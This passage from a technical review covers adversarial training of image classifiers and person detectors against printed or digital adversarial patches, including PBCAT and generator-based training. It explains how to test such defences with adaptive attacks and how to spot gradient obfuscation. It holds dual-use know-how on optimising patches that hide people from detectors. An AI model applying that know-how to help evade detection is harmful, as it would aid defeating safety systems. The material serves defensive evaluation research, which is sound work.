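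Since $K$ has to be small, a lot depends on where the program puts the patch and which pattern it starts from. Researchers first studied both choices in image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label.

### Finding a harmful location

Adversarial training originally used perturbations that cover the whole image but change each pixel only slightly. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that such training gave little protection against visible patterns confined to one region. A face recogniser trained this way was right less than 40% of the time under a strong attack that put a pattern on spectacle frames.

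They therefore trained on adversarial rectangles. The program first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then uses PGD to optimise the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. On a face image of 224 by 224 pixels, with one position every five pixels, the search takes on the order of a thousand forward passes. A shortcut uses a single backward pass to find how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-scoring positions.

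The undefended face recogniser had an accuracy of 41.2% when a patch covered 10% of the image and 9.8% when it covered 20%. After training with the full search on squares covering about 10% of the image, its accuracy was 97.3% and 63.2% at those sizes, and 44.1% when the patch covered 25%. The protection extended somewhat beyond the size used in training but weakened as the patches grew. The test patches were universal and optimised on only 27 photographs, so a more thorough attack might have reduced accuracy further.

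Searching with a grey rectangle finds where covering the image does the most harm, which may not be the best place for an adversarial pattern. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimised location and content together. After each change to the patch's pixels, they tested moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the move that raised the loss most, if any did. They used images of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of 8 by 8, which they kept out of the centre to avoid covering the object's main features. Half the images in each training batch had no patch.

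The table shows the share of test images that each classifier got wrong under the strongest attack tested, which optimises the patch's location. CIFAR10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Patches in training | Error on CIFAR10 | Error on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random pixels, random location | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, random location | 63.3% | 16.4% |
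| Adversarial, optimised location | 45.1% | 10.6% |

The second row shows training on patches of random pixels, a control missing from the person-detector studies. This training gave almost no protection on CIFAR10 and only a little on traffic signs, while training on adversarial patches at random locations helped far more on both. For these classifiers, most of the protection therefore came from the optimised pattern. The result may not carry over fully to person detectors, where a patch also covers part of the body.

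Optimising the patch's location requires five times as many forward passes per step. When Rao and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50 forward passes, training with patches at random locations did better on CIFAR10, with an error of 35.7% against 56.5%, because the budget allowed 50 pixel updates instead of 10. On traffic signs, a limited search that tried one random direction per step did best, with an error of 10.4%, compared with 20.0% without any location search. So a defender with limited computing power may gain more from extra updates to the pattern than from a thorough search for the worst location.

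These classifiers were also much weaker against longer attacks. The one trained with 25 inner steps on adversarial patches at random locations had an error of 16.4% against 10-step attacks and 57.2% against 1,000-step attacks.

### Starting from a better patch

All of these methods optimise a separate patch for each image. Rao and colleagues found that training on such patches also protects against universal patches. For universal patches aimed at one of the ten classes, their training with optimised locations cut the error from 74.8% to 9.1%. Metzen and colleagues, however, found almost no protection when they trained a classifier on patches optimised for single images. Against the strongest universal patch they could find, the trained classifier had 6% accuracy, compared with 2% for an undefended one.

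The datasets, patch sizes and test attacks differ, but the number of inner steps probably explains part of the disagreement. Rao and colleagues used 25 steps, and Metzen and colleagues used only five. Five steps may rarely be enough to turn random pixels into a harmful patch.

An earlier method, universal adversarial training, avoids starting from scratch by keeping a single patch throughout training and improving it by one step per batch. Metzen and colleagues found that a classifier trained this way was 41% accurate against patches optimised from random pixels but only 9% accurate against patches optimised from pieces of real photographs, apparently because it had learned to resist the patches that one kind of search finds.

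Their own method, meta adversarial training, stores 1,000 starting patches, each made from a training photograph. For each image, the program tries five of them at random, picks the most harmful and improves it with five gradient steps. The classifier then trains on the improved patch $\delta^{(K)}$, and the program moves the stored patch $\Xi$ a quarter of the way towards it:

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\delta^{(K)},\qquad \sigma=0.25.$$

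Over time, the stored patches become good starting points for the current weights. To keep them from becoming alike, the program gives each patch its own step size and target, which is the wrong label it is meant to produce. The resulting classifier was 53% accurate under the strongest attack. On clean images it was 59% accurate, compared with 55% after ordinary training.

Rao and colleagues also found no loss of clean accuracy, but Wu and colleagues did. Their most robust traffic-sign classifier was right on 92.5% of clean signs, compared with 98.7% for the original.

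Metzen and colleagues also tried their method on a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector. They placed one small patch in each image, always away from the lights. Under attack, the undefended detector's AP, averaged over classes at an overlap threshold of 0.1, fell from 0.41 to 0.09, while the best defended detector's fell only to 0.38. When training used one stored patch and one gradient step, AP under attack fell to 0.17, so keeping several patches and improving them for longer both seem worthwhile.

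The undefended detector's recall fell from 0.47 to 0.37, much less than its AP. Most of the drop in AP therefore came from false detections of traffic lights, so the result is mainly evidence about appearing attacks, whereas a patch on a person's body is usually meant to hide the person.

### Several people in one image

A classifier needs one patch per image, but an image for a person detector may show many people, each with a patch. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the earlier methods too expensive. They estimate the number of passes through the network for each weight update, with $n$ people in the image:

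| Method | Passes per update | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, $k$ steps and $t$ locations per step | $n\,k\,(1+t)$ | 500 ($k=25$, $t=4$) |
| Wu and colleagues, $t$ locations and then $k$ steps | $n\,(t+k)$ | 240 ($t=30$, $k=30$) |
| Metzen and colleagues, $p$ candidate patches | $n\,(p+1)$ | 24 ($p=5$) |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

The computation probably grows by less than the factor $n$. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image, so a program can improve the patches on all four people at once, as Li and colleagues do themselves. Only the search for locations becomes harder with more people, because the program has to work out which move on which person raised the loss.

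Li and colleagues did not train detectors with the earlier methods, saying these would be difficult to adapt. They estimate that their own method needs less computation per update, but they did not directly compare how well the methods protect detectors.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

Li and colleagues' method, patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT), combines strong changes to small areas of a person with faint changes to the whole image.

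After placing patches at random on about half of the objects, the program divides each patch into an 8-by-8 grid of sub-patches and averages the size of the gradient within each sub-patch. A large gradient means that small changes to those pixels have a large effect on the loss. The program keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages and leaves the photograph unchanged in the other 32. This replaces a search for the most harmful location and needs no extra passes.

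The faint perturbation changes every pixel in the image by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hardly visible. Its purpose is to prepare the detector for texture attacks. Large, strong patches would be a more direct preparation, but they can hide too much of the person, whereas a faint perturbation can cover everything and still leave the person recognisable. The complete training image is

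$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+M\odot\delta_p+\delta_g,\qquad |\delta_p|\le \tfrac{64}{255},\quad |\delta_g|\le \tfrac{4}{255},$$

where pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\delta_p$ is the change inside the patch, $\delta_g$ is the faint change to the whole image, and $M$ is 1 in the selected sub-patches and 0 elsewhere.

The limit of 64/255 means that these training patches change the image much less than printed ones do. On a dark jacket, the patch can raise a pixel's value from 40 to at most 104 out of 255, whereas a printed patch could make it white. The person also remains partly visible through the altered squares. PBCAT therefore gives the detector little training on people partly hidden by an opaque object.

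To save time, the program computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, then updates the weights and the perturbations together. It trains on each batch eight times in a row, carrying the perturbations over from one repetition to the next. Eight patch updates of 8/255 each add up to the limit of 64/255. To keep the total number of passes the same, the program goes through the whole dataset only an eighth as many times. The approach comes from earlier work on classifiers, where it is called "free" adversarial training. Its drawback is that the program computes each perturbation for the weights as they were before their latest update.

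Li and colleagues took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on COCO with eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours when they used only the faint perturbation. The longer run used 352 card-hours, slightly fewer than the 384 that Ji and colleagues needed to retrain YOLOv2 once, although the hardware and detectors differ.

The 44 hours don't include the adversarial training of the backbone, which other researchers had already done on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues consider such a backbone necessary for success. They found none for the YOLO family and did not test any YOLO detector. This is a significant gap, since many patch attacks target YOLO models. Anyone defending a YOLO detector this way would first have to train its backbone adversarially.

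### Protection on three detectors

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT by running new white-box attacks on each retrained detector. They used the 2019 patch attack on INRIA images and two texture attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, on a computer-rendered person in front of photographed backgrounds. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the clothing so that it works from all sides, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

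The table gives AP for people at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The rows marked "faint only" are for detectors trained with the same group's earlier method, which perturbs the whole image but uses no patches.

| Detector | Training | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| | faint only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
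| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | faint only | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| | faint only | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT gave strong protection with little loss of accuracy on clean INRIA images. The patch attack lowered AP by 18 points, compared with 59 after ordinary training, while AP on the clean images was 95.4% instead of 96.2%. AP on clean images of the rendered person rose from 86.4% to 92.5%. The texture results are more surprising, because nothing in the training images looked like patterned clothing. However, the earlier method, which uses no patches, had already achieved almost half of the improvement against the 2019 patch.

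Li and colleagues also rebuilt Ad-YOLO, the defence with a separate class for patches, on Faster R-CNN. Its AP under the 2019 attack was 39.0%, barely above that of the undefended detector. This supports generating patches during training, though a competing group's version on another detector may work less well than the original Ad-YOLO.

As expected, old patches optimised on the ordinary Faster R-CNN did less damage to the PBCAT version than new ones optimised against it. Old patches from two other attack methods reduced the ordinary detector's AP to 31.7% and 54.4%, but the PBCAT version's AP only to 90.9% and 86.3%, respectively.

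Protection was weaker against patches optimised for individual images. In a test on COCO, these patches covered 1 to 5% of each object's box. AP for people was 17.5% after ordinary training, 30.1% after training with the faint perturbation and 34.5% after PBCAT. People in COCO are harder to detect than those in INRIA even without patches, and the paper gives no score on unpatched images for comparison. Still, PBCAT's gain over training with the faint perturbation was 4.4 points, compared with 21.5 against the 2019 patch.

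PBCAT protected the other two detectors unevenly. It raised FCOS's AP under the patch attack by only four points, and AdvCaT remained much more harmful to FCOS than AdvTexture. Training with the faint perturbation alone made FCOS considerably worse against the patch. For DN-DETR, PBCAT raised AP under the patch attack by 54 points, and AdvTexture was the more harmful of the two textures.

Architecture may not be the only reason for these differences. Li and colleagues trained FCOS and DN-DETR with smaller patches and halved the limit on pixel changes to 32/255. They also don't report clean AP for these two detectors, so it is unclear how much the training lowered their accuracy on clean images. A defender with a different model cannot assume that the Faster R-CNN figures will carry over.

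When Li and colleagues tried patches made for one PBCAT detector on another, they always did less damage than white-box attacks, but sometimes only slightly less. Patches made for FCOS reduced the AP of DN-DETR to 59.9%, compared with 56.3% for patches made for DN-DETR itself.

### Which parts of PBCAT matter

Li and colleagues also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of the method left out. The table compares these versions with ordinary training and with the earlier method, again using AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

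| Perturbation in training | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patch only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patch and faint | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of sub-patches and faint | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half with the largest gradients and faint | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

The last row shows the full method. The paper gives 60.2% for AdvTexture in its main results but 63.3% in two of its ablation tables, and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are about twice the earlier method's.

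Training with square patches alone gave no protection, even against a square patch. This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues, whose first retraining on pasted patches made YOLOv2 much more robust to a new attack. The most obvious difference is that Ji and colleagues pasted finished patches at full strength, while those in PBCAT can change each pixel by only a quarter of its range. The poor result is therefore evidence against using mild square patches alone, but little evidence about pasted patches in general.

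Adding square patches to the faint perturbation raised AP against the 2019 patch by 17 points but lowered it against both textures, which looks like overfitting to one shape of attack. Choosing sub-patches by their gradients reversed the drop. The choice mattered, since using a random half of the sub-patches did worse against all three attacks. Li and colleagues did not test gradient-selected patches without the faint perturbation, so it is unknown whether those patches can protect a detector by themselves.

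The results were also sensitive to the settings. AP under AdvTexture was 50.8% with 16 sub-patches instead of 64, and 20.4% when the program selected individual pixels. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% reduced AP to 19.0%, and keeping 30% reduced it to 43.7%.

Training with larger patches did not make the detector more robust to larger attacks. With 16 sub-patches, widening the training patch from 0.28 to 0.57 of the bounding box's diagonal lowered AP under AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. AP under AdvCaT changed little, from 46.2% to 43.6%.

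Swings of 30 or 40 points between neighbouring settings make it hard to predict how PBCAT would perform on another dataset or detector. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The comparisons also use the same three attacks as the main results. If Li and colleagues chose 64 sub-patches and a share of 50% because these did best in these comparisons, the main results are probably somewhat too favourable, and testing on an attack that wasn't used to choose the settings would give a fairer estimate.

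## Testing the retrained detector with new patches

A test with new patches can begin only when the detector is finished. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender later changes the weights, the patches from that attack no longer count as new, and the tester has to optimise another set. Athalye and colleagues also ask defenders to make specific claims that others can check. For a person detector, the claim might be an AP of at least 60% at an overlap threshold of 0.5 when everyone in the image carries one square patch covering up to 10% of their bounding box and the attacker knows the weights.

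The tests below start with the cheapest. A good result in one of them is a poor guide to the next.

### Clean images and neutral patches

The tester first runs the original and the retrained detector on images without patches. The difference in AP measures how much accuracy retraining loses in ordinary use. Counting false boxes separately is also useful. A good score on images without patches is not evidence of robustness. In the experiment of Ji and colleagues, the undefended detector had the best such score.

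The next test uses neutral patches with the same size and positions as the adversarial patches. Bayer and colleagues fix the random seed so two versions of a test image differ only in the content of the patches. They then report how far AP falls from its value with grey squares, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of occlusion. Noise squares are a useful second control because they have the sharp contrasts that grey squares lack. Neutral patches test how well a detector finds partly covered people, but not its robustness to an optimised pattern.

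### Old patches and new patches

Patches made for the original detector show whether the training worked at all, and how the retrained detector would fare against someone who reuses one. These test patches should come from different optimisation runs than the training patches. For each detector, Bayer and colleagues optimise four validation patches with the same settings as the training patches but never train on them. The detector then can't score well by memorising individual patches, but it can still do so by learning features shared by all patches that one method makes for one detector.

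The main test uses new patches:

1. Freeze the weights of the retrained detector.
2. Start from random pixels and optimise a patch on one set of images until the detector's scores stop falling.
3. Repeat this from several other random starts, and also from old patches and pieces of photographs.
4. Pick the most harmful patch on a second set of images.
5. Measure AP with that patch on a third set, and report the spread between runs as well.

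The starting points matter, as Metzen and colleagues found with patches grown from photographs.

Averaging over the runs would understate the danger. Suppose five runs reduce AP to 62, 60, 41, 61 and 59%. The mean is 57%, but an attacker needs only one patch and will use the one that gives 41%. Athalye and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, which takes the most harmful attack for each image and then averages over images. If two patches each hide half of the people, but different halves, recall is 50% with either patch and zero by this measure. An attacker who has to choose a patch in advance can't switch between images, so the result for the worst single patch is more realistic, though the stricter measure is more cautious.

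With either measure, the true worst case may still be lower than the AP the tester finds.

### Other attacks, other detectors and printed patches

A detector may withstand one version of an attack and fail against another, so the tester varies the patch's training loss, size and position. The loss can target objectness, the score for "person" or both. Bayer and colleagues test patches with sides 25, 50 and 75% as long as the bounding box's shorter side. On a box 120 pixels wide and 300 high, these patches cover 2.5, 10 and 22.5% of the area. Zhang and colleagues also examine how patch size affects defences before they turn to whole garments. The number of patches matters too, as the AP of YOLOv3 with the Ad-YOLO defence fell from 71.1% to 63.8% when Zheng and colleagues went from one patch to three.

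At three and a half hours per patch, testing every combination of three losses, three sizes and five starts takes 45 runs and more than six days on one graphics card. A tester with less time could try every combination briefly and do long runs only for the most harmful ones. Either way, the results apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Transfer attacks, which use patches made for another detector, represent an attacker who doesn't have the weights. They also check the white-box test. A white-box attacker can use these patches too, so if one does more harm than the new patches, the white-box search has failed. A good score under transfer attacks is weak evidence of robustness by itself. The version of FCOS that Li and colleagues trained with PBCAT kept an AP of about 80% with patches made for Faster R-CNN, but only 58% with patches made for FCOS itself.

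Printed patches are tested last because each takes time to print and photograph. Zheng and colleagues photographed theirs from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles up to 90 degrees to either side and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened as distance increased, with AP rising from about 60% to 85%. They also weakened in brighter light. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on. An average over all distances and angles can therefore hide a serious failure at close range. Bagley and colleagues instead display the patches on a flat screen, which makes comparisons fair and repeatable but leaves out the folds of a worn patch.

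Photographs can expose faults in a defence even if the printed attack is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, a defence that locates patches and removes them, was among the best on digital images but fell behind many others on photographs, where it tended to mistake people for patches. This result counts against Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are enough because printing weakens attacks.

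A paper can use the word "physical" without testing printed patches. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the word refers to the kind of attacker, and all the patches are digital. Printed tests also don't always use new patches. Ji and colleagues printed patches from their held-out set, which they had made for earlier detectors. Li and colleagues used four videos from the makers of two existing texture attacks. To test a new patch in print, researchers must first optimise it against the retrained detector.

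### Training against a patch generator

An experiment by Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, shows how much results can differ between old and new patches. They retrained five detectors against a generator, a neural network that turns 100 random numbers and a target class into a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. They first trained the generator to fool the unchanged detector, then trained the two in alternation. They updated the generator's weights to make its patches more harmful, and the detector's weights to predict the correct boxes with and without a patch. Making a patch takes only one pass through the generator, so the detector can be trained on new patches throughout without a long search for each one.

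The tests used appearing attacks, in which a patch is meant to make the detector report an object of a chosen class where the patch is. Each patch covered 5 to 25% of a COCO image and could lie anywhere in it. The generator made patches for all 80 COCO classes, but the tests used only the ten that the *APRICOT* researchers had chosen. The scores are AP averaged over those ten classes (mAP), and no overlap threshold is stated. A detector that has learned to report nothing at a patch might still miss the person behind it, so the scores do not directly measure how well the detector resists hiding attacks.

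Gittings and colleagues made the test patches with two methods not used in training. One adjusts the pixels directly, as in *APRICOT*. The other uses a "deep image prior": it optimises a network that generates the patch, which gives the patch a different texture. They optimised both kinds of patch against each detector before retraining and again afterwards, and used squares of random noise as a control.

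Retraining changed mAP on clean images by less than one point for every detector, and raised mAP on images with noise squares by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The table gives the results for the directly optimised patches. The last two columns show how much of the lost performance the retrained detector recovered.

| Detector and backbone | Undefended | Retrained, old patch | Retrained, new patch | Retrained, noise | Recovered, old | Recovered, new |
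|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 33.06 | 5.63 | 36.39 | 90% | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.49 | 36.63 | 7.34 | 38.86 | 94% | 8% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 30.94 | 4.43 | 33.93 | 90% | 3% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.00 | 28.27 | 7.91 | 37.14 | 73% | 12% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.36 | 40.55 | 14.89 | 40.38 | 100% | 29% |

The share recovered is

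$$R=\frac{A_{\text{retrained}}-A_{\text{undefended}}}{A_{\text{neutral}}-A_{\text{undefended}}},$$

where $A_{\text{undefended}}$ is the score of the original detector with a patch made for it, $A_{\text{retrained}}$ is the score of the retrained detector with the patch under test, and $A_{\text{neutral}}$ is the score of the retrained detector with a neutral patch. A value of 0 means that retraining achieved nothing, and a value of 1 that the pattern does no more harm than a neutral patch. For Faster R-CNN with the ResNet-50 backbone,

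$$R_{\text{old}}=\frac{33.06-3.86}{36.39-3.86}=\frac{29.20}{32.53}\approx 0.90,\qquad R_{\text{new}}=\frac{5.63-3.86}{32.53}=\frac{1.77}{32.53}\approx 0.05.$$

An attacker with access to the retrained detector's weights can make new patches that undo almost all of the benefit of retraining. A defender who tests only with old patches would miss this, because retraining repairs nine tenths of the damage those patches cause.

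Mask R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone kept the most protection, with an mAP of 14.89 under new patches compared with 4.36 before retraining. Its results for outlining objects, which it does in addition to drawing boxes, follow the same pattern. Gittings and colleagues call this protection substantial but incomplete, though the detector still scored 25 points lower than with noise. The larger backbone alone probably doesn't explain the protection, because Faster R-CNN with the same backbone recovered only 8%. With old patches, Mask R-CNN scored slightly higher than with noise, so the score with noise is not an upper limit.

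The patches with the different texture, even old ones, did more damage to the retrained detectors. On Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, mAP was 4.75 before retraining, 9.71 afterwards with the old patch and 5.11 with a new one. Across the five detectors, retraining recovered 16 to 41% with old patches of this kind and 1 to 30% with new ones. An attacker could therefore defeat much of the protection by using another method, without seeing the new weights. Gittings and colleagues suspect that their generator produced too few kinds of patch, perhaps because of the training length or settings.

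Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse found a narrower gap in their earlier work on image classifiers, *Vax-a-Net* (2020), which trained VGG-19 against a similar generator. With a patch covering 10% of the image, the undefended classifier was right 4% of the time. After training, it was right 64% of the time with old patches and 41% with new ones.

The 5% figure is also not typical of person detectors. Ji and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not test neutral patches, so the figures here use each retrained detector's clean AP in place of $A_{\text{neutral}}$. The figure is still 5% for Faster R-CNN in the generator experiment with new patches, but it is 52% for YOLOv2 after three rounds of retraining and 69% for Faster R-CNN after PBCAT, both against the 2019 type of patch. The attacks and training methods differ too much to rank these results, but they show that protection does not disappear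 at a fixed rate.

The raw scores should also appear beside the ratio. If the attack on the original detector was weak, the denominator is small, and a gain of a few points looks like a large recovery.

### When the attack fails but the weakness remains

A detector can score well under attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. The simplest cause of a weak attack is stopping too early, as the thousand-step attacks on Rao and colleagues' classifiers showed. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until the search converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing power artificially, since a model that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust. A tester can plot the detector's score against the number of attack steps and keep adding steps until the curve is flat.

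A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. Some defences make the gradients zero, random or misleading even though harmful patterns still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from one 2018 conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the classifier but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradients. Their attack cut the accuracy of the version that combined the encoding with adversarial training from the published 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the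 encoding had given 47%. The combined version did worse because it had been trained only against a weak attack.

Five signs suggest that an attack has run into blocked gradients:

- An attack with a single step does more harm than one with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do more harm than white-box attacks.
- The attack doesn't always succeed even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
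- Random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- A looser limit on the attack, such as a larger patch, does not make it more successful.

A classifier defended with thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images made to fool another classifier reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Gittings and colleagues' detectors pass this check, because new patches did more harm than old ones in every case.

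Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is free of gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the five checks are not enough to rule out gradient obfuscation.

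The danger is probably smaller for plain adversarial training than for defences that filter the image first. Athalye and colleagues found no blocked gradients in the adversarially trained classifiers of Madry and colleagues, and Li and colleagues attacked PBCAT directly because its gradients are fully available. But training can also produce gradients that point the wrong way, without anyone intending it. A tester should check for such gradients in a retrained detector too, especially if the training used only short attacks.

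Many defenders now run adaptive attacks of their own, but these often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their attacks needed no new techniques, were simpler than the defenders' own, and mostly consisted of gradient descent on a better loss. A common mistake among the defenders was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to a particular defence.

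Tramèr and colleagues emphasise the attack's loss function because, if a lower loss does not reliably mean a more successful attack, even a perfect optimiser can produce a harmless patch. For a person detector, the tester should therefore confirm that the loss falls when people disappear from the final output and rises when they reappear. Where gradients are unreliable, Tramèr and colleagues recommend also trying attacks that use only the model's scores or decisions.

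Testing on held-out patches can be misleading even when the optimiser works properly, if those patches come from the same runs as the training patches. This may be true of the patches Ji and colleagues held out. Holding out whole attack methods is a harder test, as Zheng and colleagues' results for Ad-YOLO show. After retraining on their large dataset, Ad-YOLO reached an AP of 71 to 79% (overlap threshold 0.5) against five attack methods included in the training data, but only 22% and 38% against two they had left out. Those two attacks may be stronger, but another retrained defence kept an AP above 70% against both, so it was still possible to detect people in these images.

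### The disputed result of Ad-YOLO

Ad-YOLO, the version of YOLOv2 with an extra class for patches, did very well in one white-box test and very poorly in another. In the original test, Ji and colleagues measured an AP of 80.31%, compared with 33.93% for the undefended detector. When Li and colleagues tested the defence with their own adaptive attack, its AP was 39.0%, compared with 37.3% undefended. Ad-YOLO recovered 88% of the drop from clean AP in the first test and 3% in the second.

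Besides using different attacks, Li and colleagues tested a different version of Ad-YOLO. No code had been published, so they rebuilt it from its description, and they replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN to compare all defences on one detector. On clean INRIA images, their version scored 90.0%, six points below the undefended Faster R-CNN, whereas the original Ad-YOLO had lost only about one point.

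Changing the detector may matter because the original attack lowered objectness and so had to hide the patch as well as the person. Faster R-CNN makes its final decision with a separate score for each class, so an attack can lower the "person" score and leave the "patch" score high. If the original result depended on objectness, it should disappear on Faster R-CNN.

The retest therefore does not refute the 80.31% figure for YOLOv2, but it is good evidence that adding a patch class does not protect every detector. The original figure is still doubtful, because the new patches did less harm than the held-out old ones.

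In a third set of results, from Zheng and colleagues, Ad-YOLO raised AP under attack from 21.7% to 57.0% on YOLOv2 and from 46.4% to 72.8% on Faster R-CNN. They tested it with old patches, which they had made for the undefended detectors. They also seem to have used Ad-YOLO differently, to find patches and erase them before the image reached the detector. Their figures are compatible with both other sets of results, since a defence can work against old patches on Faster R-CNN and still fail there against new ones.

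A new attack on the original YOLOv2 version could resolve the dispute. It would lower only the "person" score and start some runs from the held-out old patches. If the tester keeps the most harmful patch from each run, the result will be at least as harmful as the old patches were.

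## Why retraining leaves room for new patches

New patches lowered the AP of every retrained detector in these tests, even where old patches had become almost harmless. To explain this, it helps to have a name for the set of patches an attacker could present that would still hide a person. This set is the detector's attack surface. For a universal patch, "hide a person" needs a number, for instance that the detector misses at least half of the people who carry it. If $S$ is again the set of patches the attacker can use, and $r_{\theta}(\delta)$ is the detector's recall on people with patch $\delta$, the attack surface is

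$$\mathcal{A}(\theta)=\{\delta\in S : r_{\theta}(\delta)\le 0.5\}.$$

Retraining changes the detector's weights $\theta$, which changes which patches fool it. Some old patches stop working, others may still work, and some that used to be harmless may become effective.

The argument that an attacker will find a new patch has three premises:

1. Training constrains the detector only on the patches it samples and on patches like them.
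2. The attacker chooses a patch after the defender has fixed the weights.
3. The attack surface still contains at least one patch, and a search can find it.

The claim about sampling follows from the loss function, which includes only the patches used in training. Detectors usually respond to similar patches in similar ways, so training also gives some protection against patches that resemble the training ones. This would explain why the held-out patches of Ji and colleagues did little more harm than the ones they trained on. The claim about timing holds for a white-box tester and for anyone who attacks a detector already in use.

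The claim that an effective patch remains after retraining is empirical. The mathematics of training doesn't guarantee it, and no patch could fool a detector that ignored everything inside the patch. The evidence is that searches keep finding effective patches, though their effectiveness varies widely. A failed search can't refute the claim, because a better search might succeed, but a proof could refute it for a particular detector, and such proofs exist for limited patch sizes.

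The number of possible patches makes it plausible that retraining leaves room for new ones. A colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 adjustable values, since each pixel has one for red, green and blue. Even if each value could only be 0 or 255, the number of different patches would have more than 81,000 digits. Ji and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO on 160 patches. But most possible patches look like static and do little harm, so their number alone doesn't show that effective new ones remain after retraining.

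### A toy detector with four patch values

A toy example, far simpler than any real detector, shows how retraining can fix one patch and expose another. The patch has four values $p_1,\dots,p_4$, each between −1 and 1. The detector computes the score

$$3+w\cdot p=3+w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3+w_4p_4$$

and reports a person if the score is above 0. The 3 stands for the evidence from the rest of the body, and the weights $w$ determine how strongly the detector responds to the patch.

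| Weights $w$ | Score with (−1, −1, −1, −1) | Score with (−1, −1, 1, 1) | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1) | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first row is the original detector, which misses a person with the patch of all −1. Suppose the defender retrains on that patch and gets the weights in the second row. The old patch now gives a score of 2.5, and patches close to it don't hide the person either. But if the attacker raises the last two values together from −1, the score falls, and the detector misses the person once both reach 0. At (−1, −1, 1, 1) the score is −2.5, which is lower than any patch could make the original detector's score. Among the 16 patches that use only −1 and 1, one hid the person before retraining and two do so afterwards.

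No patch hides the person from the detector in the third row. The attacker's best move against any of these detectors is to give each patch value the opposite sign to its weight, so the lowest possible score is

$$\min_{p}\,(3+w\cdot p)=3-\big(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|+|w_4|\big).$$

The general fix is therefore to keep the sum of the absolute weights below 3. This sum is 4 for the original detector, 5.5 after retraining and 2 for the third detector. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the same result for linear classifiers in general. A defender who trained on this formula would protect against every patch at once, but no such formula exists for deep networks.

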